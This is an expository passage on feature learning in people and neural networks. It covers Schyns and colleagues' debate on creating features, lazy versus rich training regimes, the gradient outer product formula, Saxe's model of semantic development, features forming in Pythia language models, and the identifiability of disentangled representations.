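The percentage of correct answers would be a poor measure here, because some people say "different" more readily than others. Goldstone used a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates sensitivity from this kind of bias. In its simplest form it is

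d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the proportion of different pairs that a person calls different, F is the proportion of identical pairs that the person calls different, and z converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve. Someone with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of about 2. Someone with H = 93% and F = 31% says "different" more often but also has a d′ of about 2, so the two are equally sensitive.

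Volunteers who had sorted by size became better at judging size than volunteers who had sorted by brightness or had no training, and sorting by brightness likewise improved judgments of brightness. The improvement was greatest at the boundary between the two categories. For example, if sizes 1 and 2 belonged to one category and sizes 3 and 4 to the other, the largest gain was in telling size 2 from size 3. In one case, people also became worse at noticing differences in the dimension they had not sorted by.

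Schyns and colleagues describe a neural network that shows how such a boundary effect could arise. Its feature detectors respond to different values along a dimension, and those near the boundary make the most sorting errors. Each error draws other detectors towards that point, so the detectors become densest near the boundary, where fine distinctions matter most. This process adjusts existing detectors. Similarly, Goldstone's volunteers could already see size and brightness, so his results show that sorting can change perception but not that it can add a feature.

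### What helps people acquire a feature

People most clearly need a new feature when they have to sort things in a way their existing features don't allow. The Martian who knows only glasses needs "handle" once it has to tell them from mugs. But people's features can also change when the old ones are good enough. In a commentary published with the article by Schyns and colleagues, the psychologists Pepper Williams, Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr describe training people to name "Greebles", invented figures that all have the same arrangement of parts. Over ten one-hour sessions, the trainees kept getting faster even once they made few mistakes. Trainees, but not beginners, also became worse at recognising a part when the other parts had moved slightly. This suggests that the trainees had started to use the whole arrangement. In their reply, Schyns and colleagues accepted that people's features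 go on changing with experience.

People are also more likely to acquire new features when the useful parts are not obvious. Schyns and colleagues recommend smooth, continuous shapes that people could divide in many ways and whose important parts have no familiar names. But less obvious parts can also make a task too hard. In one experiment by Thibaut, six-year-olds had to distinguish creatures whose legs were grouped three and one from creatures whose legs were grouped two and two. They succeeded when the legs always looked the same, but not when the legs varied in size and angle.

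Feedback probably helps, but people can pick up new parts without much of it. Schyns and colleagues say that learners discover the categories from the consequences of their mistakes. But nobody corrected Thibaut's adults, and Schyns and Murphy did not tell their students which test answers were wrong. In another experiment, Rodet and Schyns showed students ten cells without telling them that the cells formed two categories. For one group, five cells contained blob *a* and five contained *b* joined to *c*. For the other group, five contained *a* joined to *b* and five contained *c*. When the students later saw all three blobs joined together, the first group tended to divide them into *a* and *bc*, and the second into *ab* and *c*.

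Exposure to objects can matter even before people have to sort them. Folstein, Gauthier and Palmeri (2010) showed people complex objects and found that correlations among the objects' features affected how the people later learned categories of new objects. Schyns and colleagues reply to critics that people can learn features from regularities in what they see, but that subtle features take many more examples when people have no hint that the features exist.

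The order in which people learn categories matters because it determines which features they already have when they encounter a new one. Schyns and colleagues give the example of people learning a category XYZ, whose members contain *x*, *y* and *z* joined together. People who already know X and Y can represent it as *x* plus *y*. People who know X and XY already use *x* plus *y* to represent XY, so they also need *z*. If so, only the second group should learn to distinguish XYZ from XY. However, the article reports that only the first group did, which contradicts the explanation but may be a slip in the wording.

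### New features or new weights?

A sceptic could say that volunteers in these experiments had all the features from the start and only learned to pay attention to them. Many theories of categorisation calculate how different two objects seem by adding up their differences on each feature, multiplied by a weight for attention:

difference = w₁|p₁ − q₁| + w₂|p₂ − q₂| + … + wₙ|pₙ − qₙ|

Here p₁ and q₁ are the two objects' values on the first feature, and so on. For the mug at (4, 3, 1) and the glass at (4, 3, 0), only the third term can be above zero, and it equals w₃. If w₃ is 0, the learner treats the mug and the glass as identical, just as a learner with no handle feature would. Schyns and colleagues accept that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a missing feature from one with a weight of zero, so they say any evidence for feature creation has to be indirect.

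They consider the experiment on the order of categories their best evidence of this kind. Both groups used *x* and *y* to sort cells, so neither feature had a weight of zero. If these were the only features, both groups should have responded the same way when the blobs were apart.

But a sceptic could say that the joined shape *xy* was a feature all along and that learning XY first raised its weight. The group that learned XY first could also have given more weight to whether the blobs were touching, which people can surely see without training. Schyns and colleagues respond to reweighting explanations in general by arguing that a theory can fit any result if it can add features after the result is known. They also find it implausible that people have a feature ready for every shape they might ever need. Joining two different kinds of blob from a set of just 100 would give 4,950 shapes, even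 if each pair could join in only one way.

In another commentary, the psychologist Thomas Palmeri does not think that needing a large number of features makes a theory implausible. He points out that psychologists once considered it implausible that people store many individual examples of a category, but theories that assume this are now among the most successful. He also argues that shifting attention among many features is fairly simple, whereas nobody had specified in detail how people create the right new one. Schyns and colleagues reply that networks with hidden units already do part of this, although they concede that no existing system creates features in a way that clearly matches human psychology.

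Later experiments have tried to separate changes in perception from changes in how people decide on an answer. *Categorization training increases the perceptual separability of novel dimensions* (Soto and Ashby, 2015) discusses a 2001 study in which Goldstone and Mark Steyvers created new dimensions by gradually morphing one face into another. People who learned to sort faces along one of these dimensions transferred some of that learning to a new task in which one of the two original dimensions had been replaced.

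Soto and Ashby tested whether category training also makes such a dimension separable, meaning that people perceive its value independently of other dimensions. Cup height is separable from cup width, for instance, if a cup looks equally tall whether it is wide or narrow. Perception varies a little each time someone looks at the same object, so the formal definition compares whole distributions:

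P(perceived *A* | *A*, *B*₁) = P(perceived *A* | *A*, *B*₂)

The condition is that changing dimension *B* does not alter how people tend to perceive dimension *A* when the true value of *A* stays the same. Soto and Ashby found that people with category training came closer to meeting this condition than people without it, both in direct tests and in a mathematical model that separates perception from decision strategy.

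This is better evidence of a perceptual change than outlines or reaction times. It counts against the idea that training only teaches people a new way of answering, but it does not show that the dimension was absent beforehand, because the brain could have built it by reweighting simpler features at an earlier stage.

Evidence from the brain has the same limitation. Schyns and colleagues cite work showing that practice at spotting small differences changes electrical activity over the visual cortex within a tenth of a second of an image appearing. Early brain-imaging results from the Greeble studies also suggested that part of the temporal lobe became more important as people became experts. These findings help locate the effects of learning, but stronger connections between existing cells could produce them without any new kind of detector.

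### Can a feature be new if it comes from old ones?

Schyns and colleagues say that some new features cannot be derived from the features a learner already has. Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, point out that this could mean more than one thing. It could mean that the visual system cannot compute the new feature from earlier signals at all, which they call absurd, since everything we see has to come from the signals in our eyes. It could also mean that the feature is not a weighted sum of earlier ones, which is plausible but unremarkable, because neural networks with hidden units routinely learn such features.

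Hummel and Kellman are most interested in the third possibility. A feature such as squareness is an abstract property that no list of patterns on the retina can define. A square of a new size or in a new position produces a new pattern, and much of any pattern has nothing to do with being square. They say that nobody had shown how a learner discovers such a property.

Schyns and colleagues admit that this is difficult and offer only part of an answer. They compare raw visual input to dough. A bear-shaped mould can press a bear into dough that had no arms or legs beforehand, and a learner could similarly store a whole shape before dividing it into parts. General tendencies in perception, such as a preference for long, smooth outlines, would make some shapes easier to pick out. This may explain how a learner could store one square, but not yet how it recognises all squares.

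They also describe a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Passing a current between electrodes in a solution of metal salts made metal threads grow. The device had no sound detector at first, but depending on which electrodes received current, the threads could become sensitive to sound, and eventually the device could distinguish a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100. It is a good counterexample to the claim that a physical system can never gain a new ability to detect something, but it does not show that people learn categories in a similar way.

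Some of the disagreement comes from the word "feature". Dawson (2001), in *Feature development, object concepts, and the scope slip*, argues that Schyns and colleagues create a conflict between two requirements. A scientific explanation of the mind needs a fixed set of basic mechanisms, but people also need to learn to detect new features. Dawson thinks the conflict disappears once we stop treating properties of objects as properties of the learner's representations. For example, a handle is part of a mug, not part of the state in the learner that detects it. Schyns and colleagues invite this confusion by defining a feature as a "property of a distal stimulus that is an element of cognition".

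Dawson holds that a learner can start detecting handles without gaining a new kind of mental building block. The hidden units described earlier fit this view because training changes only their weights.

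## When does a neural network learn features at all?

Training can change some of a neural network's weights far more than others. The weights leading into a hidden unit determine which feature it detects, and the weights leading out determine how the network uses its response. A network can classify every training picture correctly by adjusting the outgoing weights while its hidden units still detect whatever they happened to detect before training.

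In the earlier two-pixel example, a network had to pick out the pictures whose pixels differ, and a hidden unit that detected "both dark" made this easy. Suppose the network instead has a hidden unit with arbitrary weights, 0.7 for the left pixel and 0.4 for the right, and a constant of −0.6, and training never changes these numbers.

| Left | Right | Untrained hidden unit | 1.5 × left + right − 5 × hidden unit |
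|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column is exactly right, even though the unit is a poor detector of anything in particular. A network with thousands of random units can fit much larger sets of pictures in the same way.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) compared two networks trained to detect whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. They froze the first layer of one network at its random starting weights and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer mistakes on new ones, and its first-layer weights came to form a pattern shaped like glasses.

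Theorists call training lazy when a network fits its data while its internal features barely change, and rich when those features change substantially. Lazy training resembles what psychologists called fixed-space learning in people, because the learner only finds new weights for features it already has. Feature learning has no agreed definition, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyone accepts one minimum requirement, that training must change the hidden units' responses to a given example.

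### The scale of the starting weights

A network with two weights shows what makes training lazy. Its input is always 1. The weight *w* leads into a hidden unit and the weight *a* leads out of it, and both start at the same value *c*. The output is *a* × *w* − *c*², so it starts at 0, and the target is 1. Gradient descent keeps *a* and *w* equal, so training ends when *w*² − *c*² = 1.

| Starting weight *c* | Final weight *w* | Change in *w* | κ |
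|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | +905% | 50 |
| 1 | 1.414 | +41% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10.05 | +0.5% | 0.005 |

All three networks end up with the correct output. But when *a* is already 10, a tiny shift in *w* changes the output a lot, so *w* hardly has to move. In a real network, each hidden unit has many incoming weights, and if they all change by half a per cent, the unit still responds to almost the same pattern as before.

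The last column comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. For a squared-error loss, their measure is

κ = (distance from the target) × (curvature) ÷ (slope)²

The slope is how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights, and the curvature is how quickly that slope changes. In the miniature network κ equals 1/(2*c*²). If κ is far below 1, the network reaches its target before its slopes have changed much, and training is lazy. Chizat and colleagues show that almost any adjustable model, not just a neural network, becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number.

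They also tested whether laziness affects what a network learns. They trained a larger network on data generated by a small "teacher" network with three hidden units. Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 hidden units in the larger network. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the incoming weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the incoming weights barely moved, even though the loss fell. The lazy network learned to match the teacher's outputs on the training data without learning the teacher's features.

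In a version with 100 inputs, Chizat and colleagues found that performance on new data got worse as the starting weights got larger. The researchers also made standard image-recognition networks lazier, and these networks performed no better than some classical methods that use fixed features. They concluded that lazy training probably does not explain why neural networks succeed at difficult tasks such as recognising objects.

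*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports a similar result for a task based on XOR. Networks learned a continuous version of the two-pixel problem with some of the inputs held back. Those with small starting weights handled the held-back inputs correctly and ignored irrelevant differences between inputs. Lazy networks failed on the held-back inputs because their hidden units still computed random combinations of the inputs.

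### Width and learning rate

Much of the theory of lazy training came from the study of very wide networks, meaning networks with many hidden units in each layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed what happens as the width grows without limit. A kernel is a function that gives a similarity score for two inputs. The one they used multiplies the output's sensitivity to each weight for one picture by the same sensitivity for another picture, and adds up the products:

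K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w)

If the kernel's score is high for two pictures of cups, a training step that raises the "cup" output for one also raises it for the other. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, with their scaling of the weights, the kernel stays constant during training, so training doesn't change which pictures the network treats as alike. The kernel depends on the network's depth, the function its units apply and the spread of its starting weights, but not on the training labels.

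A wide network can learn even if each of its hidden units barely changes. Suppose 10,000 hidden units each contribute to the output, and the network multiplies their total by 1/100, which is one over the square root of the width. To raise the output by 1, each contribution only has to increase by 0.01, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 1/100 = 1. If the network multiplies the total by 1/10,000 instead, each contribution has to increase by 1. This smaller multiplier forces the individual units to change more, and theorists used it to obtain very wide networks that do learn features.

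The lower layers of a lazy network also contribute to learning. Jacot and colleagues note that each hidden unit changes less as the network gets wider, but that the changes together still significantly affect the output. So a large improvement in the output does not show that any single unit has become a cup detector.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of ways to set the layers' multipliers, the spread of the starting weights and the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) as a network gets wider. If the learning rate is too high, the numbers in the network grow without bound, and if it is too low, the output never changes. Every remaining choice leads, at infinite width, either to feature learning or to training with a fixed kernel, but never both.

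The usual settings are on the lazy side. They require the learning rate to shrink in proportion as the network gets wider, to keep training stable, and the features then stop changing. Yang and Hu proposed rescaling the first and last layers so that the weights in every layer can change as much as possible without making training unstable. They tried this on Word2Vec, a method that gives each word a position in space so that similar words end up close together. In their infinitely wide network with feature learning, the names of American cities separated from the names of states, whereas the positions in the fixed-kernel version were essentially random.

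These theorems describe the limit of infinite width after a fixed number of training steps, so they don't imply that ordinary networks are lazy. Yang and Hu say that narrower networks with the usual settings do learn features, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. But Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the common practice of training an already trained language model further, may be nearly lazy.

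Recent work treats the two regimes as ends of a range. Where a network falls on it depends on the relative scale of its layers as well as the overall scale. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) derives conditions under which features change most, including starting the second layer with larger weights than the first. This may be because, as in the miniature network, each step in *w* is proportional to *a*. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes a single setting that moves a network from lazy to rich, and the features barely change until that setting passes a threshold.

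Richer training is not always better. Above that threshold, networks trained on a series of tasks forgot more of the earlier ones the more their features changed. For example, if a network changes its hidden units to recognise chairs, those units may no longer work for cups. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that intermediate regimes can generalise best, depending on the task.

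### Which inputs the first layer comes to favour

When features do change, they tend to change towards the inputs that have most influence on the output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues express this as a formula for each layer of a trained network:

WᵀW ∝ average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over the training examples

W is the table of weights leading into the layer, *x* is the layer's input, and ∇f(x) lists how much the network's output would change if each part of *x* changed slightly. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

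If, in every picture, the "cup" output rises by 3 for each unit of brightness added to a handle pixel, by 1 for a rim pixel and by 0 for a corner pixel, then ∇f is (3, 1, 0). Multiplying each pair of entries gives the right-hand side.

| | Handle | Rim | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Rim | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each diagonal entry on the left-hand side is the sum of the squared weights leading out of one pixel. The formula therefore predicts that this sum is nine times as large for the handle pixel as for the rim pixel, and zero for the corner pixel. The off-diagonal entries show which pixels the hidden units combine.

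Part of this match is unavoidable, because a pixel whose outgoing weights are all zero cannot affect the output, whatever the network has learned. The interesting claim is that the proportions also match. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved this for some special training procedures, such as training one layer at a time from zero, and tested it for ordinary training.

They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks on tabular data. The median correlation between the two sides of the formula was above 0.85, and the trained weights matched the right-hand side more closely than they matched the starting weights. For the first layers of networks that judged photographs of faces, the correlations were about 0.97 or higher. The match was better in narrower networks and in networks with starting weights near zero, where other theories also expect feature learning.

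One of their experiments showed a network switching from fitting its training data to learning features. They trained it on 500 pictures of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, with a small star in the corner that was white for one kind and black for the other. The network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures without any feature learning, so that score didn't show whether it had found the most useful feature. Its accuracy on new pictures was only about 80 per cent. As training continued, its first layer gave more and more weight to the star, and accuracy on new pictures rose to 99.38 per cent.

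The same process also works without a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fitted a standard method with a fixed kernel to data, measured which inputs most affected its output, and increased the weight on those inputs. Repeating these steps let the method learn features, and it outperformed the best earlier methods on two collections of tabular tasks. This supports the idea that influence on the output drives feature learning, but it does not prove that gradient descent works the same way inside every network.

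Later work still uses the formula, but treats it as approximate. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) takes the square root of the right-hand side and reports that the match is typically close but not perfect, and varies with the starting weights, network design, data and training procedure. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) relies on the formula for mathematical tasks and describes the two sides as highly correlated. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, alongside laws that researchers have measured but not yet derived from first principles.

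The formula concerns what affects the network's output, which may differ from what makes something a cup. For instance, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and the pixels that influenced its output were mostly around the eyes.

### Containers and seats before cups and bowls

A network learns some features before others. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) calculated this order exactly for a simple type of network. It has one hidden layer of linear units, with no bend at zero, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns.

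The network receives an object's identity and has to produce the object's properties. The example below uses four objects, in the same layout that Saxe and colleagues used for animals and plants.

| Property | Cup | Bowl | Chair | Stool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in a kitchen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds soup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Supports a sitter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a handle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
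| Has a wide rim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a backrest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a round seat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns, called modes. Each mode pairs a contrast between objects with the properties that go with it, and its strength is called its singular value. We can find the strengths by counting how many properties each pair of objects shares. Each object shares three properties with itself, two with its partner and one with each of the other two objects.

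- What all four objects have in common: 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the strength is √7, or about 2.65.
- Containers against seats: 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the strength is √3, or about 1.73.
- Cup against bowl, and chair against stool: 3 − 2 = 1 for each, so both strengths are 1.

The contrast between containers and seats is stronger than the contrast between cup and bowl because it accounts for more of the table.

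Each mode has to pass through both layers of weights. If *c* is its strength in the layer before the hidden units and *d* its strength in the layer after them, its strength in the whole network is *a* = *c* × *d*. Gradient descent changes *c* in proportion to *d*, and *d* in proportion to *c*. When the two start out small and equal, this gives

τ × (rate of change of *a*) = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *s* is the mode's singular value and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. While *a* is small, the mode grows in proportion to its current size, at a rate set by *s*. A strong mode therefore pulls ahead early. The time for a mode to grow from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value is approximately

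t = (τ/*s*) × ln(*s*/ε)

With ε = 0.01, a network with a hidden layer learns the four objects' common properties in about 2.1τ, the contrast between containers and seats in 3.0τ, and the contrasts within each pair in 4.6τ. Without a hidden layer, the learning time is τ × ln(*s*/ε), which gives 5.6τ, 5.2τ and 4.6τ. The weaker modes then finish slightly sooner, because they have a smaller *s* to reach.

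These are the times at which the modes finish growing, and their growth periods overlap. The next table uses the full solution to show how much of each mode the network has learned. The last column gives the network's output for "has a handle" when the input is the bowl. The correct value is 0.

| Time | Common to all | Containers against seats | Cup against bowl | "The bowl has a handle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
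| 1τ | 43% | 16% | 7% | 0.11 |
| 2τ | 99% | 86% | 36% | 0.28 |
| 3τ | 100% | 99% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 5τ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

Partway through training, the network predicts to some degree that the bowl has a handle, although no example showed a bowl with one. This happens because the network learns that the bowl belongs with the cup before it learns how they differ. The error peaks at about 0.30, and would approach 0.5 if the starting weights were much smaller. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with false beliefs in children, who sometimes say that worms have bones.

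The hidden units go through the same stages. At the start, the cup's hidden state is equally far from the bowl's and the chair's. At 2τ, it is about 1.6 times as far from the chair's as from the bowl's. The inputs don't make a cup any more like a bowl than like a chair, so this grouping comes entirely from the properties the network had to predict.

The *Supplementary Information* by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli sets out the assumptions behind the calculation. Learning has to be gradual, and the starting weights have to be small and balanced between the layers. The inputs also have to be uncorrelated and of a standard size. If the four objects are equally common, meeting this last condition halves every entry in the table of properties, and the times become 3.7τ, 5.2τ and 7.8τ, but their order stays the same.

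The most important assumption for cups and chairs is that the network's input already identifies the object. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this input could be the output of an image-recognition network. So the model explains how a learner might group objects it can already recognise, but not how it recognises a cup from pixels. According to the published version of *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, learning can speed up when objects that belong together also look alike, and misleading similarities can slow it down.

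The order also doesn't fit everything known about people. Children do tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, but people often name things most readily at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming tasks usually involve older learners. They also show that their network can learn an intermediate level first if the categories at that level differ sharply enough.

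The worked example helps explain why later researchers added a square root to the gradient formula. After training, the modes have strengths √7, √3, 1 and 1 in the first layer's WᵀW, and 7, 3, 1 and 1 in the table of squared sensitivities. The strengths in the first set are exactly the square roots of those in the second. Even without the square root, the two tables have a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

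### Features that take more data

The singular values also indicate which features a network learns easily. Gradient descent gets a stronger signal from a feature that goes with many properties of many objects than from one that matters for only a few objects. Limited data makes weak signals harder to detect, because chance correlations in a sample of *n* examples are typically about 1/√*n* in size. To be distinguishable from chance, a real correlation of 0.05 therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many examples as a correlation of 0.5.

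Saxe and colleagues derive a threshold for a simple case in which a category is hidden among unrelated objects and properties. They define its coherence as

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × (objects in the category × properties in the category) / √(all objects × all properties)

Here *p* is how often the category's properties occur in its members, and *q* is how often properties occur elsewhere. If the coherence C is 1 or less, their network does not learn the category. Suppose there are 1,000 objects and 1,600 properties, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, which makes the part in square brackets equal to 1. A category of 40 objects with 40 shared properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 objects with 30 properties has a coherence of about 0.71, so the network cannot distinguish its pattern from noise.

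Some features give no signal until the network combines several inputs. In the two-pixel problem, neither pixel predicts the answer on its own, so the singular value is zero. A network whose units bend at zero can still learn the answer, but only from the signal in the two pixels combined.

Such problems quickly become harder as they involve more inputs. Suppose each picture has 60 random pixels and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of five particular pixels are dark. Knowing any four or fewer pixels doesn't help predict the answer, and there are 5,461,512 possible groups of five. Gradient descent gets almost no useful signal until some hidden units happen to respond to the right combination. Everyday objects are easier to learn because a cup's parts are informative individually as well as together.

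Rich training helps most when the answer depends on only a few combinations of many inputs. A 96-by-96-pixel photograph has 9,216 inputs, but whether it contains a cup might depend on far fewer weighted sums of them. Simon and colleagues review proofs that, when the inputs are random and the answers have this structure, networks that learn features need fewer examples than methods with a fixed kernel. The network's first layer strengthens the weights along the relevant directions, so later layers can ignore most of the remaining variation. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) makes the related point that a fitted model's sensitivities come to resemble those of the true rule after surprisingly few examples.

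Rich training helps less when a fixed kernel already suits the task. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* says that it can greatly reduce how much data a network needs when the starting kernel is poorly matched to the task. Simon and colleagues list conditions that make a network more inclined to learn the strongest patterns first, including small starting weights, more layers, noisier training steps and a penalty on large weights. But they acknowledge that each solvable model covers only part of what happens in a real network, and that no theory yet unifies these models.

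### When features form in a language model

Researchers can also watch features form in networks that are too complicated to solve. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, small language models with about 160 million and 410 million weights. They examined seven copies that Pythia's developers had saved, from step 0, before training, to step 143,000, at the end.

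They used sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of four layers in each saved copy. To decide whether two copies contained the same feature, they checked whether it responded to the same text in both. They counted a feature as lasting if they could follow it through at least four of the six copies saved after training began.

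| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features | 51 | 49 |
| Of these, present by step 1,000 | 37 (73%) | 29 (59%) |
| Faintly active before training | 35–40% | 31% |
| Rise in loss when all are removed | 0.90 | 0.52 |

At step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, the smaller model still predicted text badly, with a loss above 5 compared with about 2.9 at the end. New features appeared about 40 times faster in this opening phase than afterwards. The third row shows a range because the paper gives different figures in different places. Either way, training seems to have strengthened some lasting features that were already weakly present in the random starting weights.

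Lasting features appear early partly because of how they are defined. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be in at most three of the saved copies, so it can't count as lasting. Under a stricter rule, a feature must be in all six copies to count. One of those copies was saved at step 1,000, so the rule guarantees the result that Stecher and colleagues report, that every lasting feature was present by then. The fast rate at which new features appear early in training is better evidence that this phase is special, because it doesn't depend on which features last.

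The inputs a feature responded to settled much earlier in training than its effect on the model's predictions. Stecher and colleagues took the finished models and reset the lasting features' directions of influence to those from step 1,000, changing nothing else. This raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than removing the features altogether did. So a model may detect something early in training but take much longer to use it well.

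The removal results also need careful interpretation. A rise of 0.90 in loss means that the smaller model typically gave the correct next piece of text about 40% as much probability as before. Removing a similar number of broad features that had not lasted raised the loss by 0.57, and the margins of error overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the rises were 0.52 and 0.14.

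In the smaller model, the features that formed early and mattered most did not look like concepts. Nearly all of the effect came from 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to debris such as broken characters and fragments of Chinese text. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32, which responded to such things as word endings and expressions of cause, raised it by only 0.001.

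Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and their results depend on matching features between separately trained autoencoders. If a feature seems to appear or vanish between two copies of the language model saved during training, the change may be in the autoencoder rather than in the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) looked at the weights that Pythia-160M uses to turn its internal states into predictions. It found that separate autoencoders did not provide a consistent set of features across training, but a single dictionary covering all the saved copies did. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also trains one dictionary on several copies together.

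## What makes the learned features the right ones?

Rich training changes a network's features but doesn't necessarily improve them. For example, the network that learned to detect lipstick did so mostly from the area around the eyes. Whether a feature is the right one depends on what we want from it, and researchers apply at least three standards.

Learned features can be judged by three standards. The first is recovery, which means that the features capture the factors that generated the data. For example, if a potter varies the height of cups and the size of their handles, and a network is trained on photographs of the results, its features should capture height and handle size. The second is transfer, which means that the features still work in new tasks and settings. The third is human match, which means that they are the features people use. A network can do well by one standard and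 badly by another, so readers need to know which standard a given result concerns.

### Height and handle size, or two mixtures of them

More data doesn't always make recovery possible. Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters θ never produce the same distribution of data:

P(x | θ₁) = P(x | θ₂) for every x implies θ₁ = θ₂

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a bell curve and prints "heads" if the number is positive. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it prints "heads" 84 per cent of the time. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 give exactly the same percentage, so no number of tosses will show which setting the program uses.

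The potter's cups can present the same problem. Let *h* be a cup's height and *s* the size of its handle, both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that they are independent, that each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and that two measurements of every picture mix them:

x₁ = 3h + s and x₂ = h + 2s

Now suppose someone claims that the real factors are *u* = 0.8*h* + 0.6*s* and *v* = 0.8*s* − 0.6*h*. This is the original pair rotated by about 37 degrees. In terms of the new pair, the same measurements are

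x₁ = 3u − v and x₂ = 2u + v

| Cup | h | s | u | v | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, average handle | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Average height, large handle | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Very tall, large handle | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 7 | 4 |

Like the old factors, the new ones each have a variance of 1 and are independent. The variance of *u* is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and so is that of *v*. Their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which implies independence because the factors are Gaussian. Both pairs of factors give x₁ a variance of 10, x₂ a variance of 5, and the two a covariance of 5. With averages of zero, those three numbers determine the whole distribution. Any other angle of rotation would fit equally well, so a learner that sees only the pictures has no reason to prefer height and handle size.

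The rotation does little harm to transfer, because the weighted sum 0.8*u* − 0.6*v* recovers the height *h*. It matters more for interpreting features one at a time, or for predicting what happens when the potter enlarges a handle, which changes both *u* and *v*.

The tie depends on the bell curves. Suppose the potter makes only two heights and two handle sizes, so that *h* and *s* are each either 1 or −1. A tall cup with a large handle then has *u* = 1.4 and *v* = 0.2. No other kind of cup has *u* = 1.4, so anyone who knows *u* can work out *v*, while the height still gives no information about the handle. So we can identify the true pair by its independence, up to order, sign and scale. Independent component analysis uses this, and Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

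But that proof covers only weighted sums, and a photograph is not a weighted sum of a cup's properties. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the original features. Darmois showed in 1952 that, for any first feature, one can construct a second that is independent of it. For example, the first could be a cup's height plus its handle size, and the second could be the percentile of its handle size among all cups with the same total. Percentiles are evenly spread at every total, so the second feature is independent of the first.

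### What pictures alone leave open

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general result about learning without labels. They call a representation disentangled if it has separate features for the separate factors that generate the data. They proved that if there are two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new factor depends on every old one but their distribution stays the same. The original and scrambled factors can generate the same pictures, so a method that sees only pictures must fail to separate at least one of the two sets.

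Under the theorem, a method can still succeed in practice, but only if the assumptions built into it happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether six popular methods had such assumptions. All six were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and redraws the picture from them. Each method added a penalty meant to encourage separate features. The researchers ran every method with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts per strength on seven collections of images, producing 12,600 networks.

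The researchers knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score how well each network had separated them. The choice of method explained on average 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random start. A network with a good random start and a poorly chosen penalty strength often scored higher than one with a well-chosen strength and a poor start.

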